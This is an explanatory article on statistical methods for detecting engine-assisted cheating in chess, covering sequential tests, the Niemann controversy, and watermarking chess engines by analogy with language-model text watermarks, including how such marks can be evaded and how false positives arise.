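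Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, prove that this blind spot affects every statistic that depends only on the positions' difficulty and on an unordered list of the player's results, including average loss and match rate. A cheat could get help in difficult positions and play slightly worse than usual elsewhere, leaving all the totals normal.

Investigators could remove part of the blind spot by using Regan's probabilities differently. If they gave more weight to matches that the model considered unlikely, the two players in the example would get very different scores. Turk and Polson instead use the order of the moves. They record how difficult each position was and how good the player's move was, then plot each move as a point, with difficulty on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical axis. Joining the points in order makes a path. Their main statistic is the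 signed area that this path sweeps out, known as the Lévy area:

A = ½ Σ (cₜ₋₁qₜ − cₜqₜ₋₁)

Here cₜ is the difficulty at move t and qₜ is the quality of the move, each measured relative to its average. The area is positive if good moves tend to come just after difficult positions, and negative if they tend to come just before. For example, if the difficulty over three moves is 0, 1, 0, the area is +½ when the quality is 0, 0, 1 and −½ when it is 1, 0, 0, although the average quality is the same in both cases.

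In Turk and Polson's model, an honest player's moves get worse as soon as positions get harder. The path traced by difficulty and move quality then runs back and forth along a line and encloses an area of about zero on average. A cheater in the model notices a difficult position and plays better one move later, which produces a positive area.

That delay is a questionable assumption, because a real cheat would want the engine's advice for the difficult move itself. If quality rose and fell exactly in step with difficulty, the two products in the formula would cancel and the area would be zero, the same as for an honest player. Turk and Polson's full statistic combines six areas, one for each pair of the following: move number, difficulty, quality and a running count of engine matches. Some of the other areas might detect help without a delay, but the paper's main simulations don't test this,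 and in one comparison the area for difficulty and quality alone did almost as well as all six together.

### A test that can run after every game

Testing a player after each round also raises the false-positive rate, because each test is another chance for an honest player to fail. At a threshold of z = 1.96, one honest player in 40 fails a single test. If an official applies the same threshold after each of ten equal batches of games, adding the new results to the old ones, about one honest player in ten will fail at some point.

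Turk and Polson avoid this with a running test that works like a series of bets against the player's honesty. The investigator starts with a stake of 1. After each game, they calculate how unusual its six areas are compared with a reference set of honest games. The result is a p-value, p, the share of honest games that would be at least as unusual. The investigator then multiplies the stake by

f(p) = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²)

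A typical game with p = 0.5 multiplies the stake by 0.64, while an unusual game with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 4.45. Under the formula, the factor averages at most 1 for an honest player, so the investigator can't expect to make money by betting against one. By Ville's inequality, a theorem about such bets, a stake of 1 then has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. This limit covers the whole series of games, so the investigator can check the stake after every game and stop at any time. The limit depends on the reference set describing the player's honest games correctly.

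In one simulated match with heavy assistance, the stake passed 100 after the tenth game. Two very unusual games each multiplied it by 17.75, and the other eight together cut it almost in half. With a reference set of 800 games, a single game can multiply the stake by at most about 17.75, so no player can fail because of one game.

Turk and Polson simulated matches of up to 60 games, in which the player made 40 moves per game. They varied the level of assistance from 0, where move quality followed the honest pattern, to 1, where it followed the cheat's pattern.

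| Assistance | Matches flagged within 60 games | Median number of games to a flag |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 0 of 400 | |
| Subtle (0.15) | 0.8% | |
| Mild (0.30) | 2.5% | |
| Moderate (0.50) | 46% | 27 |
| Blatant (0.70) | 98% | 14 |

The test had a power of 0.46 for moderate assistance and 0.98 for blatant assistance. It flagged none of the 400 honest matches, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, which is within the guaranteed limit of 1%.

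Turk and Polson simulated all of these data. A computer drew the difficulty of each move from one formula and its quality from another, without using real games or chess positions. The results show that the test can find the pattern Turk and Polson put into the data, but not how often real cheats or honest players produce that pattern. Turk and Polson say the next step is to use real games with known cases of assistance.

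They also simulated a cheat who gets engine help on a fixed number of moves per game. Over 40 games, the test had almost no power when the cheat used the engine for five or fewer of the 40 moves in each game. Its power was 0.15 with 8 assisted moves, 0.79 with 12 and 1.00 with 20. The one or two well-timed moves in Keren's experiment would be far too few for the test to detect.

The order of the moves works best when added to the totals. Turk and Polson measured how often each method scored a randomly chosen assisted game higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. One simulated cheat got a little help on every move, while the other changed only the timing of the good moves and left all the totals the same.

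| Method | A little help on every move | Only the timing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | 100% | 49% |
| Signed areas | 59% | 95% |
| Both together | 99% | 94% |

The 1% cap on false flags applies to each player separately, so searching many players is still a problem, although Turk and Polson also claim that their test removes it. If an organiser monitors 10,000 honest players with a limit of 100, the test may flag up to 100 of them. To keep the chance of any false flag below 1%, the organiser could raise the limit to a million. At the growth rate Turk and Polson estimate for blatant assistance, the stake would take about 44 games to reach a million, compared with about 15 to reach 100. They suggest averaging the stakes of all the players. This controls the overall error rate, but a high average would only indicate that somebody was cheating, not who.

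### The Niemann case

On 4 September 2022, the 19-year-old American grandmaster Hans Niemann beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament and insinuated that Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted cheating in online games when he was younger but denied ever cheating in person.

Later that month, Regan reported on two years of Niemann's games, online and in person, and told ChessBase he found no reason to suspect cheating. Amateur analysts had called Niemann's victory in the Capablanca Memorial suspicious. Regan found that Niemann had played there with almost exactly the accuracy expected of him, while his opponents had played worse than expected.

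Chess.com then published a 72-page report alleging that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some of them for prize money. Doggers reports in *Niemann Has Likely Cheated In More Than 100 Online Chess Games* that Regan agreed about those games. This didn't contradict Regan's earlier finding, because Chess.com's list ran from July 2015 to August 2020 and the two years his finding covered began after that.

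Chess.com found no concrete statistical evidence that Niemann had cheated in any in-person game, including the one against Carlsen. But it called his results extraordinary and described him as the fastest-rising top player in the modern history of in-person classical chess. DW's *Cheating row dominates as US Chess Championship opens* noted that Chess.com was moving to buy Carlsen's company Play Magnus at the time, although Chess.com denied that Carlsen had influenced its investigation. Like a long winning streak, the speed of Niemann's rise is weak evidence of cheating, because someone in any group of players has to rise fastest.

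The statistics could not settle whether Niemann had occasionally received help in in-person games. Regan's normal results count against heavy or regular assistance, but a player who received one move in a few games would get almost the same scores as an honest one. The online cheating changes the starting odds but isn't evidence about any particular in-person game. Smerdon thought the report should move people's estimates towards 50%, whichever side they had started on. He and some others had started at 10% to 20%, and some people above 80%. He expected the question to stay open unless Niemann confessed, physical evidence appeared, or Niemann kept improving under very strict security.

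FIDE's investigators found no evidence that Niemann had cheated at the Sinquefield Cup or in his other in-person tournaments over the preceding three years. According to FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case*, its ethics commission considered Carlsen's suspicion reasonable because of Niemann's confession and the Chess.com report. It cleared Carlsen of making a reckless accusation but fined him 10,000 euros for withdrawing without a valid reason.

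Niemann had sued Carlsen, Chess.com and Nakamura for $100 million. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2023, and Rediff's *Carlsen and Niemann settle dispute over cheating claims* (2023) reported a settlement that August. According to the statements in ChessBase's *Chess.com and Hans Niemann reach agreement*, Chess.com reinstated Niemann but stood by its report, and Carlsen acknowledged there was no determinative evidence of cheating in their game. The United States selected Niemann for its Chess Olympiad team in June 2026, according to ChessBase's *US Olympiad teams* (2026).

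## How can a chess engine be watermarked and the mark confirmed?

A player who copies moves from a watermarked engine also copies the developer's keyed pattern, so the watermark test doesn't require estimating how an honest player would have moved.

The idea comes from language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model scores every token in its vocabulary and picks the next one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) randomly split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each token, using the previous token as the seed, and add a constant, δ, to the scores of the green tokens. Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists from the text, without running the model, and count the green tokens. In one example, 28 of 36 tokens were green, when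 chance would give 9. The mark is weak where the model has little choice. After "Barack", for instance, the next word is almost certain to be "Obama", whatever its colour.

Desyatirikov (2026) reports in *Watermark Claims Under Test* that Anthropic's language models released after 2 August 2026 use a version of SynthID-Text, a watermark that biases the random choice of each token. Kim and colleagues argue that this kind of watermark would fail in chess, because an engine that always plays its top-scoring move makes no random choice. The green-list method needs only a set of scores to adjust, which engines have.

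### How the engine picks a marked move

The chess version of Kim and colleagues has five steps:

1. The engine scores the available moves.
2. A hash function turns the position and the key into a number that looks random. The same position and key always give the same number.
3. That number seeds a random generator, which puts a share γ of the moves on the green list and the rest on the red list.
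4. The program adds δ to the score of each green move and subtracts γδ/(1 − γ) from the score of each red move.
5. The program plays or recommends the move with the highest adjusted score.

The subtraction keeps the average adjustment at zero. With γ = 0.25, there are three red moves for every green one, and each red move loses a third of what a green move gains.

The table shows a position with four legal moves, of which the key has made C green. Scores are in centipawns.

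| Move | Colour | Engine score | Adjusted, δ = 0.5 | Adjusted, δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 30 | 29.83 | 26.67 |
| B | Red | 30 | 29.83 | 26.67 |
| C | Green | 28 | 28.50 | 38.00 |
| D | Red | −50 | −50.17 | −53.33 |

With δ = 0.5, A and B still tie for first place, so the engine plays one of them and the green list has no effect. With δ = 10, the engine plays C and gives up 2 centipawns. If B were the green move, δ = 0.5 would put it ahead of A, and the engine would give up no centipawns.

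The text watermark seeds its green and red lists with the previous token, but the chess version uses the whole position. The same knight move may therefore be green now and red a move later.

### Counting the green moves

To confirm the mark, an investigator needs the key and the record of the game. They replay the game, rebuild the green list for every position in which the suspect had to move, and count the suspect's green moves. This doesn't require the engine. If the suspect made n moves and n_G of them were green, then

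z = (n_G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

The calculation is the same as for tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability γ. In a 40-move game with γ = 0.25, a player who doesn't know the key should make 10 green moves on average, with a standard deviation of √7.5, or about 2.74. A score of 4 requires 10 + 4√7.5 ≈ 20.95 green moves, so the player must make at least 21.

The bell curve is only a rough guide for so few moves. It gives a 1 in 31,574 chance of a z-score of at least 4, but an exact calculation gives an unaided player about a 1 in 5,700 chance of making at least 21 green moves. To make a false positive as unlikely as the bell curve suggests, an investigator would have to require at least 23 green moves. The exact calculation also assumes that each move is green independently of the others, which isn't quite true when the green list has a fixed size. The method in *Watermarking Diffusion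 Language Models* (2025) colours each token independently, which makes an exact test possible.

Forced moves could inflate an honest player's score in the fair-play test, but they can't in the watermark test, because a forced recapture is green a quarter of the time, like any other move. They do make a marked engine harder to detect, because the engine has to play them whatever their colour.

### What the mark costs

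The engine will play a green move instead of a better red one only if the adjustments make up the difference. If the green move's score is v_g and the red move's is v_r, this requires

v_g + δ > v_r − γδ/(1 − γ)

which rearranges to

v_r − v_g < δ + γδ/(1 − γ) = δ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.25 and δ = 0.5, the engine gives up less than 0.67 centipawns per move by its own scoring, or less than 27 centipawns over 40 moves. It can only give up centipawns on green moves, so it loses less than 14 in a game with 21 green moves.

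Kim and Sandholm consider this analysis limited because it assumes the opponent doesn't adapt to the watermark. In chess, that assumption would not matter if the engine's scores were exact, because each move would then give up at most 0.67 centipawns of the result the engine could guarantee against any opponent. But the scores are estimates, so the real loss has to be measured in actual games.

### A mark that mostly breaks ties

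In practice, a δ of 0.5 probably weakens the engine's play by even less than this limit. Kim and colleagues used engines that communicate through the universal chess interface, a standard set of text commands. *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, by Meyer-Kahlen, specifies that engines report scores in centipawns, and all its examples are whole numbers. Stockfish's source code rounds each score to a whole centipawn before reporting it. Two moves with different reported scores are therefore at least 1 centipawn apart, which is more than the watermark can overcome at this setting, so it can change the engine's choice only when the reported scores are equal.

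This inference assumes that the watermarking program uses the reported scores. If it does, the mark does not make the moves worse by those scores, although the engine's unrounded scores may differ slightly.

An unmarked engine also has to break ties. According to *when is a law natural* (2012), a blog post about Regan's statistical model, the engine Rybka keeps its moves in a ranked list, and a move overtakes another only when its new score is higher, so tied moves stay in their existing order. At δ = 0.5, the watermark would replace an arbitrary rule like this with a secret one.

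The strength of the mark then depends on how many moves are tied. If k moves tie for first place, the marked engine plays a red move only when all k are red. If the key colours each move independently, the chance of a green move is 1 − (1 − γ)^k. With γ = 0.25, this gives:

| Moves tied for first place | Chance that the engine plays a green move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 5 | 76% |
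| 10 | 94% |

### Six engines, 100 games each

Kim and colleagues added the watermark to six engines, with γ set to 0.25 and δ to 0.5 centipawns, and had each marked engine play 100 games against its unmarked original. Each game started eight moves into the opening, and each side had 60 seconds for 40 moves. A negative rating difference means the marked engine did worse.

| Engine | z-score, marked | z-score, unmarked | Single-game AUC | Elo difference |
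|---|---|---|---|---|
| asmFish 9 | 22.9 | −2.14 | 0.79 | −10 ± 55 |
| Dragon | 47.0 | 0.15 | 0.79 | +10 ± 48 |
| Ethereal 14.40 | 33.4 | −0.87 | 0.78 | −10 ± 53 |
| PlentyChess 7.0.0 | 19.4 | 0.26 | 0.72 | −7 ± 33 |
| Stash v37.0 | 28.8 | −0.05 | 0.79 | −21 ± 44 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | 28.8 | 0.89 | 0.77 | +24 ± 31 |

Over 100 games, the marked and unmarked engines were clearly distinguishable. Dragon's z-score passed 4 after one game, asmFish's and Stockfish's after two, and the other three engines' after four, eight and nine.

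A single game was much less conclusive, with an AUC (area under the curve) of only 0.72 to 0.79, which Kim and colleagues call "not ideal". The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen marked game gets a higher z-score than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so guessing would give 0.5.

These AUCs are surprisingly low given the z-scores for the full matches. A z-score grows with the square root of the number of games, so Stockfish's 28.8 over 100 games would mean an average of about 2.9 per game if the games were equally long. If single-game scores followed a bell curve around that average, with a standard deviation of 1, the AUC would be about 0.98, not 0.77. Some games must therefore have contained far more evidence than others.

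Exact ties would explain this. In a dead-drawn position, an engine may score many moves at 0.00, so the marked engine can play a green move almost every time, while a sharp position may have no ties. Stockfish drew 79 of its 100 games, so it probably spent many moves in dead-drawn positions. Positions that recur within a game would also make the scores more uneven, because the same move has the same colour each time.

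If this explanation is right, the mark may take longer to detect in a cheat's games against people. Regan found more than one best move in only 8% to 10% of positions. Suppose a player copies every move from a marked engine, and moves tie for best in one position out of ten. The player's average z-score would reach 4 after about 210 games of 40 moves if two moves tie each time, or about 16 games if ten do. Kim and colleagues tested engines only against engines, so their figure of one to nine games may be too low for catching cheats who play people.

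### Did the mark weaken the engines?

None of the six matches showed a clear loss of strength, but 100 games are too few to detect a small one. The Stockfish developers say that measuring rating differences accurately between top engines usually takes tens of thousands of games. Stash's result is compatible with anything from a loss of 65 points to a gain of 23. Averaging all six matches, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a difference of about +2 points with a margin of error of 17, so a large average loss is unlikely, but a loss of 10 points is still possible.

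The matches also did not measure the strength an engine loses by scoring several moves, which the watermark requires. Engines normally concentrate on finding the best move, and the Stockfish developers advise against asking for more than one because the extra work weakens the engine's first choice. Kim and colleagues gave both sides in each match the same settings to keep the comparison fair, so the unmarked engine was presumably weakened too. A developer who added the watermark to a normal engine would see this loss in addition to any the matches measured.

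### Stronger marks

Kim and colleagues also varied δ for Stockfish, keeping γ at 0.25. The second column below follows from the formula δ/(1 − γ).

| δ (centipawns) | Maximum loss per move | z-score after 100 games | Single-game AUC | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 28.8 | 0.77 | +24 ± 31 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 26.2 | 0.76 | +10 ± 33 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 34.3 | 0.85 | +17 ± 30 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 42.4 | 0.92 | −24 ± 39 |
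| 10 | 13.3 | 40.5 | 0.96 | −89 ± 42 |

At δ = 10, the test could nearly always distinguish a marked game from an unmarked one, but Stockfish lost about 89 rating points, which corresponds to 7 wins, 61 draws and 32 losses. A δ of 2 looks like a better compromise, because the AUC rose to 0.85 without a measurable loss of strength.

As δ rose from 0.5 to 10, the z-score for the whole match rose by only about 40%, while the AUC went from mediocre to excellent. This fits the tie explanation, because a larger δ lets the engine choose green moves even when there are no exact ties, so games that used to contain little evidence now contain some.

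The size of the green list also affects detection. With δ at 0.5, Stockfish's z-score over 100 games was 7.9 at γ = 0.1, 28.8 at γ = 0.25, 14.7 at γ = 0.5, 6.6 at γ = 0.75 and 2.1 at γ = 0.9. The engine rarely has a good green move available when the list is very short, and when it is very long, green moves are weak evidence because players without the watermark make them often too. At γ = 0.9, even a player whose moves were all green would score only 2.1 in a 40-move game.

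### One marked move in five

A cheat could use the marked engine in only a few crucial situations. Kim and colleagues reply that such a player will still choose green moves more often than they would by chance, so the z-score will eventually cross the threshold, although it will take more games. The number of extra games can be calculated.

Let g be the share of the marked engine's moves that are green, and let f be the fraction of the player's moves that come from the engine. The player's other moves are green with probability γ. Over n moves, the expected surplus of green moves is nf(g − γ), while the standard deviation under the null hypothesis is still √(nγ(1 − γ)). The average z-score is therefore

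z ≈ f(g − γ)√n / √(γ(1 − γ))

and the number of moves needed to reach a given average z-score is

n ≈ z²γ(1 − γ) / (f²(g − γ)²)

The number of moves needed is proportional to 1/f², where f is the fraction of moves taken from the engine. A player who takes one move in five from the engine therefore has to make 25 times as many moves as one who takes every move from it before the average reaches the same level.

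If the six engines' games averaged 40 moves per side, their z-scores would correspond to green shares between 38% and 57%. The next table uses a green share of 50%, γ = 0.25 and a target of z = 4, at which the test would catch about half of players with that share.

| Engine moves per 40-move game | Total moves needed | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 192 | 5 |
| 8 | 1,200 | 30 |
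| 2 | 19,200 | 480 |
| 1 | 76,800 | 1,920 |

The last two rows are realistic for a careful cheat, since one or two well-timed engine moves per game gave a large advantage in Keren's simulations.

The ordinary match count would need fewer games to detect this player. In the earlier estimate for one engine move per game, each assisted move added 0.8 matches, so the average z-score would reach 4 after about 144 games. In the table above, each assisted move adds only 0.25 green moves. Even if the engine always played green, each assisted move would add at most 0.75, and the investigator would still need about 213 games.

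The mark may be weaker still because of when cheats ask for help. A cheat gains most from the engine when there is a strong move that they would have missed. If that move is more than 0.67 centipawns better than every alternative, the engine recommends it whether or not it is green. For a player who asks for help only in such positions, g equals γ, and the surplus of green moves averages zero however many games they play. The claim that the watermark will eventually expose occasional use therefore holds only if the player sometimes asks for help when another move is within 0.67 centipawns of the best.

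Waiting for the score to cross the threshold also means testing repeatedly, so the investigator has to fix the number of games in advance or use a running test like Turk and Polson's.

A developer who still has the engine could improve the test by leaving out positions where the engine had no real choice. Suppose a player copies all 40 moves of a game from the engine. Ten moves tie for first place in 10 of the positions, and one move is clearly best in each of the other 30. Counting all 40 moves gives an average z-score of 2.5. Counting only the 10 positions with ties doubles it to 5.1, because the other 30 add chance variation but no evidence. The developer would have to select the positions from the engine's scores without looking at the colours of the player's moves.

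Text watermarks have a similar problem when people mix in their own words. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) proves that adding up the evidence from every token is not, in general, the best possible way to detect a watermark in such text.

### Ways around the mark

Someone who copies text from a language model can paraphrase it before publishing. Kim and colleagues argue that attacks of this kind don't apply to chess, because a player can't change a move after playing it. The player can still interfere with the watermark before making the move.

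An attacker can show the engine a slightly different position, for example with a pawn on another square. The engine then uses a different green list, so its advice carries no mark for the real position. Kim and colleagues point out that this is risky, because a small change to a position can make a large difference to the best move. As a defence, they suggest a hash function that gives similar positions the same number, so that those positions share a green list.

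A player could also alter the position without any risk by turning the board around and swapping the colours of all the pieces. The result is strategically the same position, so they can translate the engine's answer back to the real board. A program that hashes the position as given would treat it as a new one. The developer can prevent this by converting every position to a standard form before hashing it.

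Stopping a cheat from using a different engine is harder. Kirchenbauer and colleagues assume that an attacker's only alternatives to the marked language model are much weaker ones. That assumption is false in chess because anyone can download Stockfish for free. A watermark in one commercial engine would catch only the cheats who chose that engine.

The mark is more promising as evidence of copying between engines, because the developer then cares about one particular engine. But the method works as a wrapper around the engine, so a rival who obtains the source code can remove the wrapper. Stockfish's code is public, so anyone could see a watermark of this kind. The method is better suited to a private engine whose users receive only its moves and scores.

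### Marked scores and a secret key

The program must also hide the original scores. Many players use engines for analysis, and the program shows them several moves with a score for each. If it showed the original scores, a player could rank the moves by those and ignore the marked recommendation. At a larger δ, the player would also sometimes see a recommended move with a lower score than another, which would reveal that the recommended move was green.

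Kim and colleagues therefore have the program show the adjusted scores. The adjustment raises green moves in the list, so a player who picks at random among the top few will still tend to play green ones, but the random choice weakens the mark. When three moves tie, 58% of the player's moves will be green if they always take the first, but only 37% if they choose at random between the first two. In the second case, the investigator needs about eight times as many moves to confirm the mark.

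If the program shows the adjusted scores too precisely, they can reveal the moves' colours. When the original scores are whole numbers and δ = 0.5, a green move with a score of 30 becomes 30.5, and a red move with the same score becomes 29.83. Anyone could read the colour from the decimals. If the program rounds these scores to 31 and 30, the gap looks like an ordinary difference of 1 centipawn.

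The watermark test works only if the key stays secret. A player who has the key can rebuild every green list and remove the mark by choosing a red move whenever several moves are equally good. They can also play extra green moves to make their moves look like the marked engine's.

For text watermarks, Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest keeping the key on a secure server that runs the test for others. The operator has to watch for people who submit many slightly different versions of the same text, because the changes in the score would reveal which tokens are green. The same attack would work on a chess server that accepted edited game records.

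An attacker can also try to work out the lists from the marked output alone. This is feasible for text if each list depends only on the previous token, because common tokens recur often. In chess, each list depends on the whole position, so what an attacker learns from one position helps only if that position recurs, as it may in a popular opening.

Because the key is secret, outsiders can't repeat the count and have to trust whoever runs the test. If the developer publishes the key to prove a case, others can check the result, but the developer then needs a new key for future games.

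## What does a positive result prove in each test?

If a player scores z = 5 in both a fair-play test and a watermark test, both scores correspond to odds of about 1 in 3.5 million, but for different events. In the fair-play test, this is the chance that an unaided player of that rating would match the engine so often. In the watermark test, it is the chance that a randomly drawn key would make so many of the player's moves green. Only the fair-play test needs a model of the player's choices, because it treats them as random. The watermark test takes the moves as given and treats only the key as random.

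| | Chess fair-play test | Watermark test |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The player chose the moves unaided, at roughly the strength of their rating | The player's moves do not depend on the key |
| Source of the predicted count | A model fitted to thousands of games by rated players | The share of moves that the key makes green |
| What must be assumed | The model fits people of that rating, and the rating is up to date | The key is random, and nothing about it influenced an honest player |
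| What rejection shows | The play is unlike that of an unaided person with that rating, whichever engine helped | The moves depend on one particular key |
| Preparation needed | None before the games, but many past games to fit the model | The developer must mark the engine before anyone uses it |
| Main route to a false accusation | A model or rating that underestimates the player | Repeated moves that the investigator counts as separate evidence |

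### A model of people or a random key

Let qⱼ be the probability that a player who doesn't know the key chooses move j. If the key makes each move green with probability γ, whatever the player does, the chance that the player's move is green is

Σⱼ qⱼγ = γ

because the probabilities qⱼ add up to 1. The player's habits cancel out, so a beginner, a grandmaster and an unmarked copy of Stockfish all have the same chance of playing a green move. Nothing cancels in the fair-play test. The chance of a match is the player's own probability of choosing the engine's first move, and the investigator has to estimate it.

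In *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) set out the two assumptions behind this argument for text: the numbers generated from the key behave like independent random draws, and a person without the key chooses words independently of those numbers. They argue that the second assumption also holds for a different language model, since it can't feasibly reproduce the numbers without the key.

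The watermark test also avoids a correction that the fair-play test needs. Regan has to adjust his scores because several of a player's moves may belong to one plan and so be connected. Sharing a plan doesn't connect the moves' watermark colours. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026), a paper on watermarking text, proves that if the record doesn't depend on the key, each distinct pair of context and choice gets an independent random score. In chess, the pair is a position and the move played in it.

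The fair-play test can give a wrong result if the investigator misjudges the player's strength. In *Pandemic Lag*, a 2021 blog post, Regan describes monitoring the US Junior Women's Championship when official ratings had barely moved for 15 months. Annie Wang, the winner, still had her April 2020 rating of 2384. For a player of her age, Regan's rough formula adds 15 points a month, or 225 in total. It then multiplies this by 0.616 because her rating was high, and by 0.707 because FIDE was already adjusting her rating in smaller steps than it uses for newcomers. This adds 98 points, for an estimated rating of 2482.

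The ten players in the event had an average official rating of 2101, which Regan's adjustment raised to 2300. The quality of their moves corresponded to a rating of 2337, with a margin of error of about 80. Honest players would therefore have looked suspicious if judged by their official ratings.

Typical match rates rise by about 1.5 percentage points for every 100 rating points, so a rating 200 points too low makes the expected match rate about 3 percentage points too low. The table shows the results for an honest player who matches the engine on 50% of moves when the model predicts 47%.

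| Moves analysed | Average z-score | Chance of reaching z = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.95 | about 1 in 860 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | about 1 in 55 |
| 4,000 | 3.8 | about 2 in 5 |

More games make this error worse, because the false surplus grows faster than the standard deviation. In the watermark test, an honest player's average z-score stays at zero however long the record is, if the key meets the conditions described below.

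To correct the model, an investigator needs games by honest players, but it isn't always clear who is honest. Regan first noticed the outdated ratings in September 2020, at a European youth championship held online with 689 competitors. Besides four particular cases, he thought at least four of another five players were probably cheating, but he wasn't confident enough to flag any one of them. After he removed the highest scores, three of the younger sections still played 83, 125 and 235 points above his projections. He had to decide how much of this unexpected strength came from cheating and how much from honest improvement, which the model was supposed to determine. A watermark test doesn't need a reference group of honest players.

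### What the evidence points to

A positive fair-play test doesn't show which engine a player used, or whether they used one at all. Strong engines agree on so many moves that an analysis with Stockfish can expose a player who used a different engine. The result would also look much the same if a grandmaster had supplied the moves, or if the player had become much stronger since their last rated event.

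A positive watermark test points to one key, and so to the program that used it. It doesn't show how the key influenced the moves. The player may have copied the moves from the marked engine, or from another program that contains a copy of it. If a developer finds the mark in a rival engine's games, the rival developer may have stolen the code or may be secretly querying the marked engine for each move. A fair-play test would be useless in that dispute, because every strong engine would fail it.

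Kim and colleagues suggest that a watermark could also expose a rival who trained an engine on the marked engine's games, since text watermarks can survive when one language model learns from another's output. This seems doubtful for their chess design, which chooses a new green list for every position. An engine trained without the key can't predict which moves are green in new positions, so it would reproduce the mark only where it had memorised the marked engine's move.

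Because a watermark identifies one engine, the investigator also has to consider how few people use that engine. Suppose 1 in 100 online players cheats, and 1 in 100 of those cheaters uses the marked engine, so 1 player in 10,000 uses it. If the investigator screens everyone with a threshold of z = 4 and the test detects half of the people using the marked engine, about 61% of its flags will be right. A fair-play test looks for cheaters using any engine, so with the same threshold, the same detection rate and an accurate model, about 99.4% of its flags will be right.

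### The same move 100 times

The simple z-score for the watermark test can fail even if nobody has misused the key. Suppose a player who has never seen the marked engine plays the same move in the same position 100 times, for example by always opening with the king's pawn. The position and key always produce the same green list, so the move has the same colour every time. With γ = 0.25, the formula predicts 25 green moves with a standard deviation of 4.33. The move is green with probability 1/4, and then

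z = (100 − 25) / 4.33 = 17.3

If the move is red, z is −5.8. The average z-score is still zero, but the colour is chosen at random once, not 100 times. The chance that all 100 moves are green is therefore 1 in 4, instead of the roughly 1 in 10⁶⁰ it would be if their colours were independent.

Milder repetition also causes false flags. Suppose an honest player plays 20 games of 40 moves each, and every game begins with the same five moves in the same five positions. About 1 random key in 45 would give this player a z-score of at least 4, compared with the 1 in 31,574 that the bell curve predicts. An investigator could leave out the opening, as fair-play tests do, but positions also recur when players move their pieces back and forth in a drawn endgame.

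The published experiments would not have revealed this problem. Kim and colleagues started their engine games from a collection of opening positions, and Kim and Sandholm started theirs from every possible early situation to make the play diverse. Someone who plays their favourite opening all year produces a much more repetitive record. In the 14 chess matches that Kim and colleagues report, the unmarked engines' z-scores had a typical size of about 0.9, close to the 1 that the formula predicts.

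Repetition can cause false positives in text watermark tests. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of an unmarked 256-token text containing a bulleted list. Each line starts with the same few tokens, and the green-list test calculates a probability of 1 in 10²¹ for such a high score.

One fix is to count each distinct pair of position and move only once, so the 100 opening moves count as a single green move. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended the equivalent for text, noting that it can also make the test more sensitive because a model often has little choice of words in a repeated phrase. According to *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), dropping the repeats brought the measured false-positive rate much closer to the predicted one.

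This fix would not be enough if the developer adopted Kim and colleagues' defence against altered positions, which gives similar positions the same green list. The same rook move in ten nearly identical positions could then have the same colour each time but count as ten distinct pairs.

### Scoring the record with the wrong keys

An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, use a more general repair, which compares the true key with random keys on the same record. For a chess record, it has four steps:

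1. The investigator counts the green moves under the true key.
2. They draw M random keys.
3. They recolour the same record with each random key and count the green moves again.
4. They calculate p = (1 + number of random keys scoring at least as high) / (M + 1).

If the moves don't depend on the true key, the true key is equivalent to one more random key. Each of the M + 1 keys is then equally likely to rank first, and the chance that p is 0.01 or less is at most 1 in 100. This guarantee holds for records of any length and requires no model of the player. Repeated moves affect the counts under all the keys in the same way.

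In the example of the repeated opening move, about a quarter of the random keys also make the move green and score 100. With 1,000 random keys, p is about (1 + 250) / 1,001, or 0.25, which is the correct probability. If the true key makes the move red, every random key scores at least as high, so p is 1.

Ranking the keys doesn't require assuming any particular shape for the scores. Calculating a new z-score from the average and standard deviation of the random keys' counts can give the wrong odds, because converting that z-score to odds assumes a bell curve. In the example, the average is 25 and the standard deviation is 43.3, so z falls from 17.3 to 1.7. The bell curve gives odds of 1 in 24 for that score, but the true odds are 1 in 4.

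Ranking also corrects for rounding. If a position has 30 legal moves and γ = 0.25, a green list of fixed size would need 7.5 moves. If the program always rounds up to 8, honest players make slightly more green moves than the formula predicts, and the surplus could become large over thousands of moves. The random keys' lists are rounded up the same way, so the surplus doesn't affect the ranking.

With M random keys, p can never be lower than 1/(M + 1), so the number of keys limits how strong the evidence can look. An and colleagues used 1,000 keys, enough for their threshold of 0.01. To match the error rate of z = 4, an investigator needs roughly 31,600 keys, and the true key has to score higher than all of them. Matching z = 5, FIDE's threshold for in-person games, takes about 3.5 million. The calculation is still manageable because it doesn't involve running the engine. For a 250-move record,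 31,600 keys require about 7.9 million green lists.

### Conditions on the key

The developer must fix the key before anyone sees the moves. Otherwise, an accuser could try random keys on an honest player's record until one gave a z-score of 4, which would take about 31,600 attempts on average. Comparing that key with fresh random keys would not expose the trick, because a key picked for its high score would still stand out. A developer can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic hash of the key before the games. The hash doesn't reveal the key, but it lets others check later that the developer hasn't switched keys.

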